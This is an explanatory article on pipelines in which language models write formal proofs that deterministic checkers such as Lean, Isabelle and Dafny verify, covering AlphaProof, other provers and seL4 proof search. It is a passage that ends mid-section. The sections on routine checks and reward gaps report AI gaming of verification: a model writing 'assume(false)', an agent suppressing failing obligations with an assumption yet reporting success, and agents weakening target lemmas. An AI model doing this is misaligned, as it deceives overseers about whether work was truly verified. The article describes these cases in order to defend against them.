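# Language-model proof attempts checked by a deterministic proof checker: how the pipelines work and where they succeed

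## What a language model and a proof checker each do

A language model can write mathematical proofs, but like its other output, they may look right but be wrong. If the model writes a proof in a formal language, a deterministic program called a proof checker can check it and accept or reject it. The model can then fail repeatedly without harm, because only the proofs that the checker accepts count.

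This division of labour works for pure mathematics and for software, where the theorem is a claim about how a program behaves. In both cases people still have work to do, most importantly deciding what to prove.

### Statements, proofs and proof assistants

The idea of separating proof search from proof checking predates language models. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a textbook by Lean's developers, describes two traditions. Programs that search for proofs aim for power and speed, and are often less reliable as a result. Proof assistants require a justification for every step, all the way down to the axioms. A proof assistant is software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one example, and Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are others.

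A formal statement is the theorem to prove, written in the checker's language, where every symbol has exactly one meaning. For example, the claim "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is written in Lean as `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`. Here P and Q are any two propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies".

When the claim concerns a program, the formal statement is a specification of what the program must do. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) gives the example of a method that searches an array for a number and returns a position. Its specification has two clauses, neither of which restricts how the method searches. If the returned value is zero or more, it is a position inside the array that holds the number. If the returned value is negative, the number is not in the array.

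A formal proof is an object that a program can check by fixed rules. In Lean, a proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking a type, as a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a list. People seldom write these expressions by hand. Instead they write tactics, which are commands that each carry out one proof step or call some automation. At any point, the proof assistant can show the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the available hypotheses. Long proofs use lemmas, which are intermediate statements with their own proofs.

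### One round of the loop

Suppose a language model receives the statement above and writes this attempt:

```
1  theorem conj_swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
2    intro h
3    cases h with
4    | intro hp hq =>
5      constructor
6      · exact hp
7      · exact hp
```

Line 2 assumes `P ∧ Q` and names the assumption `h`. Lines 3 and 4 extract two hypotheses from `h`: `hp` (P holds) and `hq` (Q holds). The goal is now `Q ∧ P`, and `constructor` splits it into two goals, first Q and then P. The model's proof uses `hp` for both, which is correct for the second goal but wrong for the first, because `hp` proves P and the first goal is Q.

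Lean rejects the file. Around the model there is usually a harness, an ordinary program that runs the checker, returns its errors and decides what counts as done. The harness sends back something like this:

```
line 6: type mismatch: hp has type P, expected Q
hypotheses:  hp : P,  hq : Q
goal:        Q
```

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) illustrates Aria, a system for writing Rocq proofs, with nearly the same mistake. Aria's harness returns the line where the proof broke, the error message and the goal at that point. With the goal and the hypotheses, which a bare notice of failure would omit, the model can easily repair the proof by changing `hp` to `hq` on line 6, then submit it again. A model that can read files, run tools and revise its work over many turns is called an agent.

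This time every tactic succeeds and no goals remain. As they ran, the tactics built a proof expression, which Lean now passes to its proof kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's textbook gives a compact proof of the same theorem, `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`. The kernel works out the type of this expression from the inside out. `And.right h` takes the second half of `h`, so it has type `Q`. `And.left h` has type `P`. `And.intro` joins the two into an expression of type `Q ∧ P`, which matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

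### Why nobody has to trust the model

That last check did not depend on where the proof came from. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own proof checker, describes a small proof kernel that contains representations of names, expressions and declarations, and the operations that infer an expression's type and compare it with another. Notation, editor support and tactics are outside the kernel. The guide uses the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's definition of the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if every search, however elaborate, ends in a proof in a small core language. Anyone deciding whether to believe the proof can then ignore bugs in the search and rely on the proof kernel alone.

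According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, because the proof kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way, even though a model is far less predictable than a tactic.

Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. If each step offers twenty plausible moves and the proof takes ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences, most of which don't lead to a proof. Real proofs are often much longer, and the useful move may be a lemma that nobody has stated yet. Checking a proof requires no such choices, because the checker follows the one sequence it is given and stops at the first step that breaks a rule.

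Checking can still be slow because some tactics do their own search and can run forever. Kan and colleagues therefore stop any single tactic after 300 seconds. Anyone can recheck a complete proof later or on another machine and get the same result. They can also use a different checker, since Lean can export its proofs to a file and people outside the project have written independent programs that read it.

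The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. For an exported Lean proof, it contains Lean's logic, the checker, and the underlying hardware and operating system. Proof kernels occasionally have bugs, so important results are worth running through a second checker. A proof about a Lean program covers the program as written, so a user who runs the compiled version must also trust the compiler. The seL4 project, which proved properties of an operating-system kernel in Isabelle, lists similar assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They include that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked the proof correctly. *What the Proofs Assume* describes failure of either as unlikely, and notes that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world.

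### Repeated attempts, and what a fallible judge would do to them

A sound checker turns an unreliable model into a useful one by simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose for the moment that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that finds the proof one time in ten is a poor prover by itself, but in thirty independent tries its chance of finding the proof at least once is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

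The formula is useful only if something can pick the good attempt out of the thirty. A judge used in place of the checker, such as a second language model or a human expert in a hurry, might accept every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.1, that judge would accept all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 31% of the 145 accepted answers would be wrong.

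More attempts don't help here. The loop stops at the first answer that the judge accepts, and that answer has the same 31% chance of being wrong whether it comes on the second try or the twenty-second. Harder problems make things much worse, because there are more wrong answers for each right one. The outcomes after up to thirty independent tries look like this:

| Chance per attempt | Who decides | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with nothing |
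|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | sound checker | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 10% | fallible judge | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 1% | sound checker | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| 1% | fallible judge | 14% | 70% | 16% |

If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success, the pipeline with the sound checker usually fails, and its operators know that it has failed. They can run more attempts, and with 300 the chance of success is about 95%. The pipeline with the fallible judge usually returns an answer, but five out of six of those answers are wrong.

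Real attempts are not independent, so the 96% is not a forecast. Attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same lemmas. If a model always proves a tenth of the lemmas in a collection and never proves the rest, its average success rate per attempt is still 10%, but thirty attempts prove no more lemmas than one. Feedback also makes attempts depend on each other. In Aria, each retry continues the same conversation, so the model can see its earlier attempts and all the error messages. Kan and colleagues designed it that way so that the model would build on earlier attempts and avoid repeating dead ends. This can make later attempts much more likely to succeed than the first, but it could also keep a model attached to a bad plan. We therefore need to measure how much repetition helps on real lemmas.

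### Automated program verifiers

Much software is verified without a proof assistant. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus adds specifications to Rust. Both come with an automated program verifier that turns annotated code into proof obligations (statements that must all hold for the verifier to accept the code) and sends them to an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides many formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The human or the model writes the code, the specification and some hints, and the verifier tries to complete the proof.

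In the array search, the code moves along the array with a counter i and returns as soon as it finds the number. The author adds an invariant for the verifier, which is a claim that holds on every pass through the loop. Here the claim is that the number does not occur before position i. Three of the resulting proof obligations are easy to follow. The invariant holds at the start because i is 0 and nothing comes before it. If the invariant holds at i and the number is not at position i, then the invariant also holds at i + 1. If i reaches the end of the array, the invariant implies that the number is not in the array, as the second clause of the specification requires.

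*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes Dafny's general method, which is to compute a weakest precondition. For a piece of code s and a desired result R, wp(s, R) is the weakest condition that must hold before s runs for it to finish with R true. If s adds 1 to i and R is the condition i ≤ n, then wp(s, R) is i + 1 ≤ n. Dafny does this through Boogie, an intermediate language, and produces the formula A ⟹ wp(s, R), where A is what the code may assume at the start. An SMT solver, typically Z3, then looks for a way to make the formula false. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there is no such way, and the program passes.

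A proof assistant produces an explicit proof that another program can examine, while an automated program verifier normally produces only the answer "unsatisfiable". Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a solver that finds a formula satisfiable can provide an example for anyone to test, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to inspect. The trusted base therefore includes both the solver and the software that translates the program into formulas. The translation matters as much as the solver, since a correct answer to the wrong formula proves nothing about the program.

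Philipp notes that Z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs, which can let a tool accept something false. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that nobody has proved either Dafny's verifier or its compiler correct, and that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both.

*AlgoVeri*, a benchmark that compares Dafny, Verus and Lean, takes a strong view of the difference. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the trust that comes from a small proof kernel as something SMT-based systems "structurally cannot provide". That looks too strong. A solver can write a certificate alongside its answer, and a small program can check the certificate. Philipp gives a miniature example with four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

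1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first adds the condition "x" and lists conditions 1 and 2 as the reason. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction, because x and condition 3 force y to be true, and condition 4 then fails. Because each step lists its reasons, the checker doesn't have to search, and it can be small enough to be proved correct itself.

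Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 so that it writes certificates, and had them build verified checkers for those certificates. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages, but the packages were the project's own examples and checkers, and the part of Verus that first translates the Rust code stayed in the trusted base. Nezamabadi and colleagues addressed translation by proving a generator of verification conditions correct for a subset of Dafny. These results suggest that having to trust the translation and the solver is a limitation of today's tools more than of the approach. Someone who uses Dafny or Verus unmodified still has to trust both.

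### The choice of statement

No checker, with or without an SMT solver, can choose the statement to be proved or determine whether that statement captures what somebody wanted. The Lean manual's section on validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the first.

The array search specification illustrates the difference. If the number occurs several times, a method that returns its last position meets the specification as well as one that returns its first, so an author who wanted the first will get no warning. Without the second clause, the verifier would correctly accept a useless method that ignores the array and always returns −1, because the remaining clause applies only to results of zero or more.

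Mathematical statements can also contain errors that go unnoticed. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other by mistake, say n > 3 and n < 2, then every conclusion follows and the proof is easy. Errors are harder to spot when the formal statement is only a little weaker than the claim people make for it. A language model can also translate requirements or mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, a task called autoformalization, but no proof checker can compare the translation with the original. In Philipp's project, a human stated the intent and reviewed the specifications for adequacy, but nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs.

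### Routine checks before a proof counts

Even with the right statement, a passing check can mislead if the file contains a way around the proof. The most common is a placeholder for an unfinished proof, written `sorry` in Lean and Isabelle and `Admitted` in Rocq. People often use placeholders to sketch a long argument and fill it in later. Lean's editor plugin puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once its own proof is complete, even if a lemma it relies on still contains `sorry`. A check for placeholders therefore has to cover everything the theorem depends on.

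Automated program verifiers also let users assume claims without proving them. Dafny treats the condition in an `assume` statement as true from that point on, and Verus has `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. Philipp mentions a research pipeline in which a model learned to write `assume(false)`, which makes any later claim provable. In an industrial case, a coding agent used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success.

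The next thing to look at is the axioms, the statements that the proof uses without proving them. A single bad one is enough. Declare as an axiom that a falsehood holds, and Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 0. Lean developments normally rest on three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, a proof may pick one.
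- `Quot.sound`: items that a chosen relation links become equal once the relation is used to group them.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including through its lemmas. If a proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result without checking it, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Any other addition to the list needs a justification.

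Finally, the statement proved must be the one originally given. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent that can edit the whole file may drop or weaken the target lemma while the file still compiles. Their harness checks that each target lemma is still there and unaltered. Changing a definition can also alter what the theorem states without any edit to the theorem itself, and so can replacing a character with one that looks like it.

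Lean has a tool for this, `comparator`. A trusted person writes a challenge file with the statement and `sorry` in place of the proof, and the agent submits a separate solution. The tool checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It builds the solution in a sandbox, because Lean files can run arbitrary code during a build, and it can also check the result with several independently written proof kernels. Lean's developers recommend `comparator` for any proof that might be malicious, and they count AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed among these.

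## AlphaProof: training a model on the checker's verdicts

A proof checker's verdicts can be used to train a model as well as to sort its attempts. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for how they turn out, and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Rewards used to be hard to obtain for mathematics, because training needs millions of them and marking a proof in ordinary language takes an expert. A proof checker can supply them automatically.

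AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known prover of this kind. In July 2024, the company announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students (Google DeepMind, 2024). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that November.

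### Translating a million problems

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate human proofs, using about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics in Lean. Each example pairs a goal with the tactic a human author used next.

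To go beyond imitation, the network needed problems to practise on. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaZero had learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and every game could start from the same position. A prover needs a new statement to prove each time, and people had written far too few in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues therefore had a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand to train this translator. The researchers then trained it further on problems that already had a good Lean version. Two correct translations can look different, so a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the experts' one. Translations that passed were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This test works only when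 a trusted formal statement is already available for comparison.

The pipeline produced about 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in several ways, and again whenever the translator improved. Many were unfaithful to the original problem. On 50 representative IMO problems, a small panel of Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct overall and 33% correct in combinatorics. Most of the training problems were probably easier than these, but even a much lower error rate would leave millions of bad translations.

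### Searching over steps

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. The network takes the current goal and hypotheses as input and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a new goal. The results form a tree, with goals as nodes and tactics as branches, and the search selects which branch to extend.

At a goal s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

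Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is high when the goal looks close to a finished proof. If L is the estimated number of steps left, then Q = γ^(L − 1) for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, Q is 0.9 when L is 2 and 0.48 when L is 8. The rest of the formula encourages exploration. π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, and τ controls how closely the search follows those probabilities. N(s, a) counts how often the search has already chosen a, and the sum counts all choices made at s. This part of the formula is therefore larger for a tactic that has a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. The weight c(s) grows slowly as visits to s accumulate.

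Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. The search then turns to the subgoal that looks hardest, which avoids wasting effort on the easy parts of a plan that can't work. The estimate of steps remaining counts only the longest branch. If a tactic splits a goal into subgoals that need three and five more tactics, the original goal counts as six steps from completion, although the whole proof has nine tactics. This favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

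A search over proof steps also suits software verification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues) queries a language model for one candidate step after another.

### Learning from proofs and disproofs

During training, a central program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so Lean can check disproofs too. Each attempt ends with a verified proof, a verified disproof or a timeout.

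The network trains only on verified proofs and disproofs. It learns to predict the tactics that worked and to estimate how many steps were left at each point. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof earns a higher total reward. The matchmaker uses failed attempts to plan what to try next. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof always proves or never solves. After each failure, it gives the statement more search, up to a cap.

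As the network improves, it finds proofs that an earlier version missed, and those become training data. This phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) running for 20 days. Producing the translations took even more, about 100,000 TPU days. Later versions of the network needed much less search. The final one solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more simulations.

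### Why a bad translation can still help

Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that n² ≥ n + 2 for every natural number n ≥ 2, and the translator drops the condition n ≥ 2. The Lean statement is false because it fails at n = 0. AlphaProof can disprove it with that counterexample, Lean can confirm the disproof, and the network gains a correct example of how to refute a claim. Another mistake might produce a statement that is true but easier or harder than the original, and a proof of it is still valid. In both cases the Lean statement doesn't match the textbook problem, but the training doesn't use the textbook problem.

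This is why the disproofs matter. If AlphaProof could only prove things, every false statement would use up search time and give nothing back.

Some incorrect translations are more useful than others. A statement with contradictory hypotheses, for instance, is so easy that AlphaProof soon proves it on every attempt, and the matchmaker moves on to other statements. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof often settled incorrect translations quickly, and that some were interesting problems in their own right.

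### What the reward leaves out

Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so the reward can teach the network only to prove the statement as written. If the statement's hypotheses contradict each other by mistake, a proof that exploits the contradiction earns the full reward, and further training of the same kind won't teach the network to report the mistake instead.

Even the standard benchmarks contained mistakes like this. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory hypotheses in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. A later audit of miniF2F's Lean version, cited in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original problems.

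A strong prover can expose some of these errors. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose model on a public collection of formalised conjectures, and it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture has been known to be true for two decades, so the error had to be in the Lean version, which lacked a hypothesis. A mistake that leaves the statement true but too easy to prove does not lead to a disproof like this.

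A model trained by reinforcement learning will also find gaps in the check itself, as one did in the pipeline Philipp mentions when it learned to write `assume(false)`. AlphaProof's training environment contained a possible gap. To test one tactic in isolation, it temporarily closed all the other goals with an axiom called `internalSorry`, which can prove anything. Hubert and colleagues made the axiom private so that the network would be less likely to use it. They also ran every finished proof through the ordinary Lean program and checked that it relied only on the three standard axioms.

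### Training again on one hard problem

If search fails on a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem alone. Gemini writes variants of the Lean statement, including simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program makes more by systematically changing the hypotheses and the goal. For a claim about all positive integers, one variant might cover only the even numbers and another might state a weaker bound. Promising variants become starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds, until a single problem has hundreds of thousands.

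A copy of the trained network then repeats the same loop of proving and disproving, practicing only on the target problem and its variants. The network learns nothing from the target while every attempt at it fails, but it can solve some of the variants, and the methods that work on them may carry over. Nobody has to supply a solution, because the variants are derived from the problem statement and Lean checks each attempt.

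Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, with geometry excluded, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, which they had kept out of training:

| Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days of further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
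| 500 TPU days of further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the compute a thousandfold, from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days, added about 15 percentage points to the solve rate. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

For the 2024 IMO, Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges, whom the team had asked beforehand, cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. Throughout the first day, the experts were unable to formalise one of the two combinatorics problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on three of the five problems.

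Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a given property. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof searched for a disproof of each candidate for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on problem 1 and 98% on problem 2, but only 7% on problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of further training on each, far longer than the contestants had. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution full points under the official rules. The total of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

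People therefore supplied the formal statements, Gemini the candidate answers, and AlphaProof the proofs, which Lean checked.

### Provers that write whole proofs

Other groups used the same reward to train models that write a complete proof before Lean checks it. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) began with a general model that sketched proofs in Lean and left `sorry` in place of each step. A smaller prover then filled in the steps. When it completed every step, the team added the finished proof and the reasoning behind the sketch to the training data for a 671-billion-parameter model.

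In the reinforcement learning that followed, the large model wrote 32 proofs for each problem. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and the training method compared its score with the other 31. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, so the choice of problems matters. Ren and colleagues kept to problems that were hard but solvable. For ByteDance's *Seed-Prover*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) dropped problems that their model proved more than a quarter of the time and added easier variants of those that were too hard. AlphaProof's matchmaker serves much the same purpose.

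Both groups added training signals for how a proof is structured, because Lean accepts any correct proof regardless of its structure. The proofs from DeepSeek's model often didn't follow the plan in its own reasoning, so Ren and colleagues added a reward in early training for including every planned lemma. They report that this improved accuracy on complex theorems. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to encourage their model to write lemmas before the main theorem.

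Seed-Prover also differs from AlphaProof on hard problems, where it adds what it has learned about the problem to the prompt instead of changing the network. Its strongest mode proposes about 5,000 conjectures related to the problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and gives the model hundreds of the most useful results as lemmas. Revising proofs using the errors Lean reported also helped a great deal. One problem from the 2022 IMO took 8,192 attempts without this feedback and a budget equivalent to between 64 and 256 attempts with it. At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards.

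The same method can be applied outside mathematics and with proof checkers other than Lean. In *Neural Theorem Proving*, Rao, Eiers and Lipizzi trained a model on Isabelle's verdicts and tried it on code that controls access to Amazon's cloud storage.

### What general-purpose agents do now

All these scores are now out of date. On PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 49 of 658 in April 2025 and Seed-Prover proved 331 of 657 in July. By November 2026, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (*EUREKA*, 2026) had proved 670 of 672 with an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model to which they gave no prover-specific training. The average cost was $0.17 per problem at list prices, including failed attempts. The two unsolved problems date from 1979 and 2021. AlphaProof's held-out Putnam problems all came from even-numbered years, so the agent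 proved every PutnamBench problem from the years on which AlphaProof needed 500 TPU days per problem to reach 56%.

According to *Aristotle* (2025), OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote its solutions in ordinary language, and human judges marked them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a few years earlier general models wrote Lean so poorly that they often needed special training, but that recent models have largely caught up.

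AlphaProof became a tool for such agents. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes their system as Gemini agents that revise incomplete proofs and can call AlphaProof on a single subgoal.

It is unclear how much the specialist contributed. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them. It solved the same Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Moalla and colleagues built a more efficient simple loop around the same language model, and it beat the full system on cost and success taken together, on a small sample of five open Erdős problems. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, they proved 50, as many as AlphaProof, using an inexpensive general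 model with a spending cap of about $0.30 per problem.

These comparisons are between a small network from 2024 and much newer, larger models, so they don't show that training on a checker's verdicts has stopped working. The developer of a general model may also have trained it on Lean problems before release. Work on specialised provers also continues. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) aims for strong results with modest computing resources, but its 32-billion-parameter model proves only 93 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) trains a model to work as an agent that uses Lean and other tools, instead of writing a proof in one go.

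Google DeepMind now uses the AlphaProof name for general-purpose agents too. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

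## seL4: searching for proofs one step at a time

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may do. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and researchers have proved in Isabelle that the code behaves as its specification requires. They completed the first such proof in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and He and colleagues put the cost at about 20 person-years. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now counts 1.3 million lines of proof, and the developers accept no code change without checking the proofs again. The proofs are still growing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, finished proving in August that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents programs from learning information without authorisation.

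seL4 has so much more proof than code that it is an obvious place to try a language model. In July 2026, at the systems conference OSDI, He and colleagues presented a system that searches for seL4 proofs one step at a time. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark. Like AlphaProof, the system searches over steps, but it learns only from human proofs and leaves much of the work to older tools that don't use a language model.

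### A theorem about a program

Many seL4 theorems are Hoare triples, written {P} C {Q}. This means that if condition P holds before program C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. In the paper's example, C is an operation called `cap_swap`. A program running on seL4 needs a capability for each resource it uses. A capability is a token that identifies the resource and what the holder may do with it. seL4 stores capabilities in slots, and `cap_swap` exchanges the contents of two slots. P requires that memory contains no dangling pointers (pointers to objects that no longer exist), that both capabilities are valid, and that each suits the slot it will move into. Q requires that there are still no dangling pointers.

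The human proof has three lines. The first, `apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)`, replaces `cap_swap` with its definition, a sequence of smaller operations that begins by writing each capability into its new slot. The second combines two tactics, `wp` and `simp`. `wp` works backwards through the sequence and computes a weakest precondition, as Dafny does. It uses lemmas that people have already proved about each operation, such as `set_cap_valid_objs` for writing a capability into a slot. `simp` simplifies the goals that `wp` produces, and Isabelle repeats the two tactics until neither makes progress. The last line only marks the end of the proof.

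The argument itself is routine. The hard part is knowing that the project has a tactic called `wp`, how it behaves, and which of many thousands of lemmas to give it.

He and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 for this proof, and turned off web search so the models couldn't find the published version. Both models recognised that the theorem came from seL4. One unfolded the definition correctly but used `wp` without the necessary lemma, which left seven goals open. The other started from a lemma called `hoare_seq_ext`, which does not exist in the library. Repair also failed after several rounds with Isabelle's error messages, which can show that a lemma doesn't exist but not which lemma to use instead.

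This was a weak test of the two models because they reasoned for about a minute and apparently had to recall lemma names instead of searching seL4's files.

### Learning from proof states

An seL4 proof script is hard to learn from because it lists commands without showing their effects. Those appear only in the proof state, the list of remaining goals with their hypotheses. He and colleagues therefore replayed existing proofs in Isabelle and recorded the proof state before every step. Each state, paired with the step that a human took next, became a training example. They obtained 181,887 pairs from 26,081 theorems.

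They used the pairs to fine-tune two small open models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The search calls the model so often that a large one would be slow and expensive. Each call contains only the current proof state, and the model returns one step. The call can omit earlier steps because the state already contains everything that remains to be proved.

### The search

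The system builds a tree of proof states and repeatedly extends the most promising ones:

```
start a tree with the theorem as its only proof state
repeat until the search budget runs out:
    choose up to 5 unexplored states with the highest scores
    for each chosen state:
        ask the model for 128 possible next steps
        run every step in Isabelle
        repair the rejected steps and run the repaired versions
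        for each proof state that results:
            if no goals remain: return the proof
            if it is a duplicate or has a counterexample: discard it
            otherwise: score it and add it to the tree
run Sledgehammer on the 16 states with the highest scores
return a proof if this completes one; otherwise report failure
```

The score depends on how likely the model considered each step on the way to a state. If the path has L steps, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

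score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α,

with α normally set to 1. Suppose one path has two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has five steps with probability 0.4 each. The sums of the logarithms are −2.3 and −4.6, so without the division the first path would win largely because it is shorter. Dividing by the length gives −1.15 and −0.92, and the search extends the second path first. Unlike AlphaProof's network, the model doesn't estimate how many steps remain.

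Isabelle rejects many of the proposed steps, but a rejected step may be partly right. If the tactic doesn't work, the system keeps the lemmas named in the step and tries them with the 12 most common tactics in the training proofs. If the step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system replaces it with the facts whose names are spelled most similarly, chosen from 128 that an Isabelle filter selects as relevant to the goal.

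A valid step can also fail to advance the proof. If the goal is "A or B", a tactic may replace it with A, which Isabelle allows because proving A would be enough. If A is false, that branch has no proof. Two Isabelle tools look for false goals. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches for small counterexamples. A third tool finds duplicate states by testing whether each of two states follows directly from the other. For one theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, leaving about a quarter to keep.

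### When Sledgehammer takes over

Sledgehammer is Isabelle's main tool for proving goals automatically. It selects lemmas that look relevant, up to 2,048 in this setup, and translates them and the goal for several external provers and SMT solvers. If one of these finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to turn it into an ordinary proof step that Isabelle can check, so the external tools don't have to be trusted.

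Running Sledgehammer on every state would be too slow, so the system calls it only after the tree search has failed. By then the search may have reduced the theorem to something easier. In one successful proof of a theorem about when two capabilities refer to the same object, the model split the theorem into cases and Sledgehammer proved each one.

Other systems combine language models and Sledgehammer differently. *IsabeLLM* (2026) has a language model write a whole proof and uses Sledgehammer to replace steps that fail. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes a workflow in which the model writes an outline with `sorry` at every nontrivial step. Sledgehammer then tries to fill these gaps in bulk, and the model splits any that remain into smaller steps. This workflow produced Isabelle proofs of several major theorems in topology. In both cases the model plans the proof before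 the automation starts, whereas the step search never has an overall plan.

### Results on the benchmark

He and colleagues used FVELER, a dataset of 29,125 seL4 theorems. The theorems not used for training formed two randomly chosen test sets and a harder third one, drawn from three parts of the project that the training data excluded. They compared their system with two earlier model-based methods that write a whole proof at once. Selene gives GPT-4o the theorem and some examples, and FVEL fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They also compared it with Sledgehammer alone and with a collection of Isabelle's standard tactics.

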